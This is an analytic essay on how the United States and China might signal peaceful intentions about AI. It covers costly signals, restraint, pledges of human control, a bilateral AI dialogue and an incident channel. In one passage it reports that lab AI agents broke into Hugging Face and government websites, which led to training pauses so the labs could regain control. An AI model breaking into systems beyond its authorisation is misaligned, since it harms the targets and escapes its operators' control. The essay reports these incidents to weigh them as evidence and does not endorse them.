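A peaceful state could afford any of these examples, but a revisionist state would want most of them for its own purposes. An army planning an invasion has at least as much reason as a hospital to find out whether its AI works, so a test facility is evidence that a state is careful but doesn't show that it is peaceful. Chip accounts look more promising, but only because an outsider might be able to check them. Inspections would then expose a cheating state, and the expense of keeping the accounts would hardly matter.

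Quek illustrates reducible costs, the least familiar of the four, with a government that builds bomb shelters for its civilians. The shelters are expensive, but they reduce its losses if war comes, so building them suggests that it is willing to fight. To reassure a rival, a state would have to spend money it would recover only by staying peaceful. Models that are easier to interpret don't meet this condition, since they would help a revisionist army find faults in its targeting software as much as they would help a peaceful one.

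CSET's three case studies go beyond reassurance between rivals. They cover military AI, government support for "democratic AI" that respects privacy and human rights, and the way companies release large language models. A company's public commitment to testing may well persuade its customers that it cares about safety, but a foreign army would need to know something different.

### Mixed messages

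Even a good signal may reach a rival alongside others. CSET calls sending more than one signal "multivalent signalling" and finds that the signals can reinforce or contradict each other. A government and a company are more believable when their messages agree. But companies lead much of the innovation in AI, may judge what they stand to lose differently from officials, and may have interests that conflict with their country's. If their messages differ from the government's, a foreign analyst has to decide which to believe.

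Signals can also harm the governments that send them in unintended ways. American support for democratic AI signals a commitment to certain values, but CSET warns that it may alienate partners who do not share them and invite charges of hypocrisy. CSET therefore advises officials to practise signalling in tabletop exercises and to discuss with allies and competitors how they would interpret each other's signals in a crisis.

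The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, sent a mixed message on 20 November 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he praised an understanding with China about human control of military AI, and also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The statements are compatible, but a Chinese official who already feared American dominance would probably remember the second.

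### Restraint by a state that expects to win

Patell and Guest examine a strategy of restraint in which the United States would show that it would not use AI to threaten another country's survival, even if it could. They call such a threat "trampling". The aim is to stop frightened adversaries from starting a war before the United States gains that ability. A rival would need to know whether the United States would use overwhelming power to end the rival's independence, but not which American data centres were military.

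Some Americans might consider this an undue concession. Patell and Guest answer that it would be in America's interest, since even a war the country was likely to win would be extremely damaging. They add that during the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a nuclear war.

Restraint is hardest to demonstrate when everyone is certain that the United States will gain a decisive lead. Sunk costs and instalment costs then fail as signals, because an aggressive state gains more from being trusted than a restrained one does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that avoiding a preventive war is worth 50 to a restrained America, which would grow rich in peace, and 80 to an aggressive one, which would dominate everyone. The restrained America would give up as much as 50 to be trusted, but the aggressive one would give up that much too.

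Tying hands is also a weak signal here. Other countries normally punish a broken promise the next time they deal with the state that broke it, but a country that dominated all the others might no longer care. Patell and Guest think a dominant America would still lose something by ruling as a tyrant instead of prospering among willing partners, but probably not enough to make its promise credible.

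They find reducible costs more promising, and suggest placing American AI chips in a country the United States has little control over. American companies could keep using the chips remotely, which would make the arrangement easier to afford. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. But the chips might have to be enormously valuable, since AI could make the attacker so rich that losing them would hardly matter. An aggressive United States might also take them back by force, unless the host destroyed them first.

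Chips held abroad could back a promise by the United States only if the host country would know when it had been broken. The host would easily notice an attack that threatened a country's survival, so the chips could back a promise not to conquer anyone. But the host could easily miss an army's quiet use of a commercial model, so the chips could not back a promise of civilian use without inspections, which are hard to arrange.

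The United States might instead try to make trampling impossible, for example by building AI that lacks the necessary abilities or refuses to use them. Patell and Guest call this a "foreclosure guarantee". It would completely reassure a rival that believed it, but the rival would have to know that every powerful American model had these limits and that there were no secret models. Dual use is a problem here too, because a model that refused to design weapons might still discover a material that improved weapons, or help build a successor without the same limits.

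Milder measures are available now. A developer could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the document that describes how its models should behave. The president could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and Congress could take more control over the use of force. Such laws would need careful wording, as Patell and Guest show with a 2014 bill on consulting Congress about war. The bill covered combat operations involving members of the armed forces that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week, so it might not cover an AI-enabled first strike that was shorter or involved no troops.

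Patell and Guest hope that several weak measures together might be enough. That is possible, but the measures share a weakness. A dominant and aggressive government could rewrite the model's instructions, replace the officials and ignore Congress. Some measures could also alarm the rival. New rules for secret AI weapons, for instance, might lead it to think that such weapons were close.

### Why uncertainty makes restraint easier

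A rival is unlikely to be certain that it faces a decisive American lead. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that AI can give anyone such a lead, a 50% chance that the United States would get it, and a 40% chance that the United States would then trample its rivals. The chance of all three is 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.40, or 6%. If the rival were certain that the United States would get the lead, the chance of being trampled would be 40%.

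If the rival would start a preventive war only when the danger exceeded 10%, the United States would need to do nothing more in the uncertain case. In the certain case, it would have to lower the rival's estimate of its aggressiveness from 40% to 10%.

Preventing a war is much easier than preventing an AI race. A government that would not risk nuclear war over a 6% chance of losing its independence might still see that chance as a strong reason to build its own AI faster. Patell and Guest set the race aside, but mention that the same fear might make foreign governments more reckless in developing AI. Even a successful strategy of restraint could therefore leave two peaceful states competing to build AI.

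### Promises of human control

In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* compares that promise with the broader one that Bessent announced after Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Bessent said the two presidents agreed that humans should always be involved when AI makes military decisions, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations.

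VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that no written statement after the talks included the new understanding. China's foreign ministry wrote only that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, and it named no limits on weapons. The American government has not explained how much human involvement is enough. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm every strike.

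A revisionist leader could easily make either promise. Even someone who wants to conquer a neighbour does not want a machine to start a nuclear war on its own, and would lose little by saying so. Keeping the 2026 promise might put an army at a disadvantage, because waiting for human approval may slow it down. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI in order to speed up its decisions. But other countries can see a missile launch and not the discussion before it, so a state could make the promise without slowing its decisions.

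Multilateral declarations on military AI have the same weakness. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and dozens of governments endorsed it, though China did not. It is not legally binding and does not provide for inspections. Its supporters want military AI to be reliable and under responsible command, but most aggressors would want that too, so endorsing the declaration is little evidence of peaceful aims. The declaration may still lead to better training and safer weapons, which would be worthwhile.

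### Pauses at American laboratories

A company that stops work gives up more than one that signs a declaration. In August 2026, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents (AI programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into the AI company Hugging Face. At the end of that month, Anthropic reported that it had halted outside cyber tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI paused training of its latest models after agents probed US government websites. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that OpenAI's agents also entered an Australian government portal.

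These pauses probably had a real commercial cost, but they are poor evidence of American intentions. The companies bore that cost, not the government, and they paused to try to regain control of their models. A revisionist government would also want that control, since an agent that attacks the wrong target is a bad weapon. Beijing also could not easily confirm from outside that the training had stopped.

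The pauses may have been evidence about how dangerous racing is. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, countries have more reason to hold back when racing is more dangerous to both of them. A company that gives up income because its agents escaped presumably believes in at least some of that danger. If Chinese officials drew this conclusion, they might consider a mutual slowdown more likely, even if their opinion of Washington did not change.

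A pause would reveal more about intentions if the US government ordered it, let foreigners verify it and kept it up long enough to sacrifice part of the American lead. A state that planned to use the lead as a weapon would lose a great deal by pausing this way, but so would a peaceful America if its rival kept working. Such a pause would resemble giving up AI altogether, the signal in the earlier table that nobody was willing to send.

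### The dialogue and the November deadline

The two governments have also started a regular dialogue on AI. On 24 September 2026, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry announced that they had held the first round as part of trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, led the dialogue. After Trump and Xi met in Washington that week, each government said it would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents.

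*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes slightly different statements from the two governments. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and promised another exchange "by November 2026". China's State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and promised the next exchange "in November 2026".

According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in command. The Shenzhen summit nine days later produced a pledge of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough.

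It is unconfirmed whether the November exchange took place. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month, and UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave the date as the 27th. Neither government appears to have published any results by early December. The exchange may have been delayed, or it may have produced nothing either side wanted to announce.

Patell and Guest would consider such talks weak but useful evidence. Diplomats can say whatever suits them, but a government that stresses the same aims year after year, in private as well as in public, gives its rival a record to compare with its actions. Governments can also use regular meetings to learn whether the other side believes them and to negotiate signals that are harder to fake. This dialogue is limited because trade officials run it. They can discuss the testing of commercial models, but they probably cannot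 commit either army to anything.

### Competing while promising to cooperate

Trump has been clear that he does not intend to slow down. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, he said the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. He also called the technology "almost completely good" but said people had to be careful with its bad elements. When he agreed to the incident channel in September, he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Days before the summit, his administration tightened its limits on China's access to chips.

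A refusal to slow down is little evidence that the United States is revisionist, since a peaceful government that wanted economic growth might also refuse. But Beijing also has to judge whether a peaceful United States would show restraint. If Chinese leaders were 80% sure that the United States was peaceful, but thought a peaceful United States had only an even chance of showing restraint, the probability of restraint would be 0.40, below the trust threshold of two-thirds. Trump's statements could therefore make China compete without making it more afraid of an attack.

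China is officially more open to regulation. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 28 September that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and that China was willing to keep talking to the United States. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reported that he linked the talks to "strategic stability" between the two countries. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that they should coordinate to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

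China may be sincere in all this, but its position also suits a country that is behind. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind, and the leader would lose the most from international rules that slowed everyone down. Yoder argued that arms control proposals are convincing when they favour the other side. Washington would therefore reveal more about its intentions by supporting limits on its own lead, as would Beijing by offering limits on something in which China was ahead.

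American officials have continued to offer verbal reassurance, though a revisionist official could say the same things. On 1 December, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said that the United States was "not pursuing the strangulation of China" but did insist on a favourable balance of power in the region. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that Trump told Xi they would never have a problem as long as the two of them were in charge. Trump had two years left in office, so his reassurance had a time limit.

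### Preventing accidents or revealing intentions

States can agree more easily on measures to prevent accidents because these measures do not have to distinguish peaceful states from revisionist ones. An aggressive state also wants to avoid a war it did not plan, so it will join too, and its rival will learn little about its intentions. The measures are still useful because a machine could start a war between two states that both wanted peace. Human control of nuclear weapons makes that less likely, whatever else their leaders intend.

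The two armed forces are working to prevent accidents separately from the AI dialogue. They held talks on crisis communication in Washington in early November and were still negotiating a memorandum on preventing accidents, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Progress had been slow, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves.

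An incident channel could also protect existing trust. Suppose an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese hospital's network. The rates of such break-ins might match those of military-looking programmes in the earlier example, at 5% for peaceful states and 10% for revisionist ones. Peaceful governments might report 80% of them as accidents, and revisionist governments only 40%, because a warning would help the victim find the intruder. If Washington reported the break-in, Beijing's belief that the United States was peaceful would stay at 0.60. If Washington kept quiet and Beijing found out, the belief would fall to 0.20.

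The channel would then help distinguish honest governments from dishonest ones as well as prevent misunderstandings, since honest governments would use it more often. But if revisionists also reported 80% of their break-ins and called them accidents, Beijing's belief would fall to 0.43 whether or not Washington reported. The victim would need records of the agent's instructions, which the company that ran it might not want to hand over. An honest government might also fail to report a break-in because the company had not noticed or disclosed it.

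The channel's value also depends on what the United States and China expect each other to report. Two months after they announced it, neither had publicly explained who would staff it or what should happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Without an agreed threshold for reporting, China could not tell whether the United States had concealed an attack or had thought the incident too small to mention.
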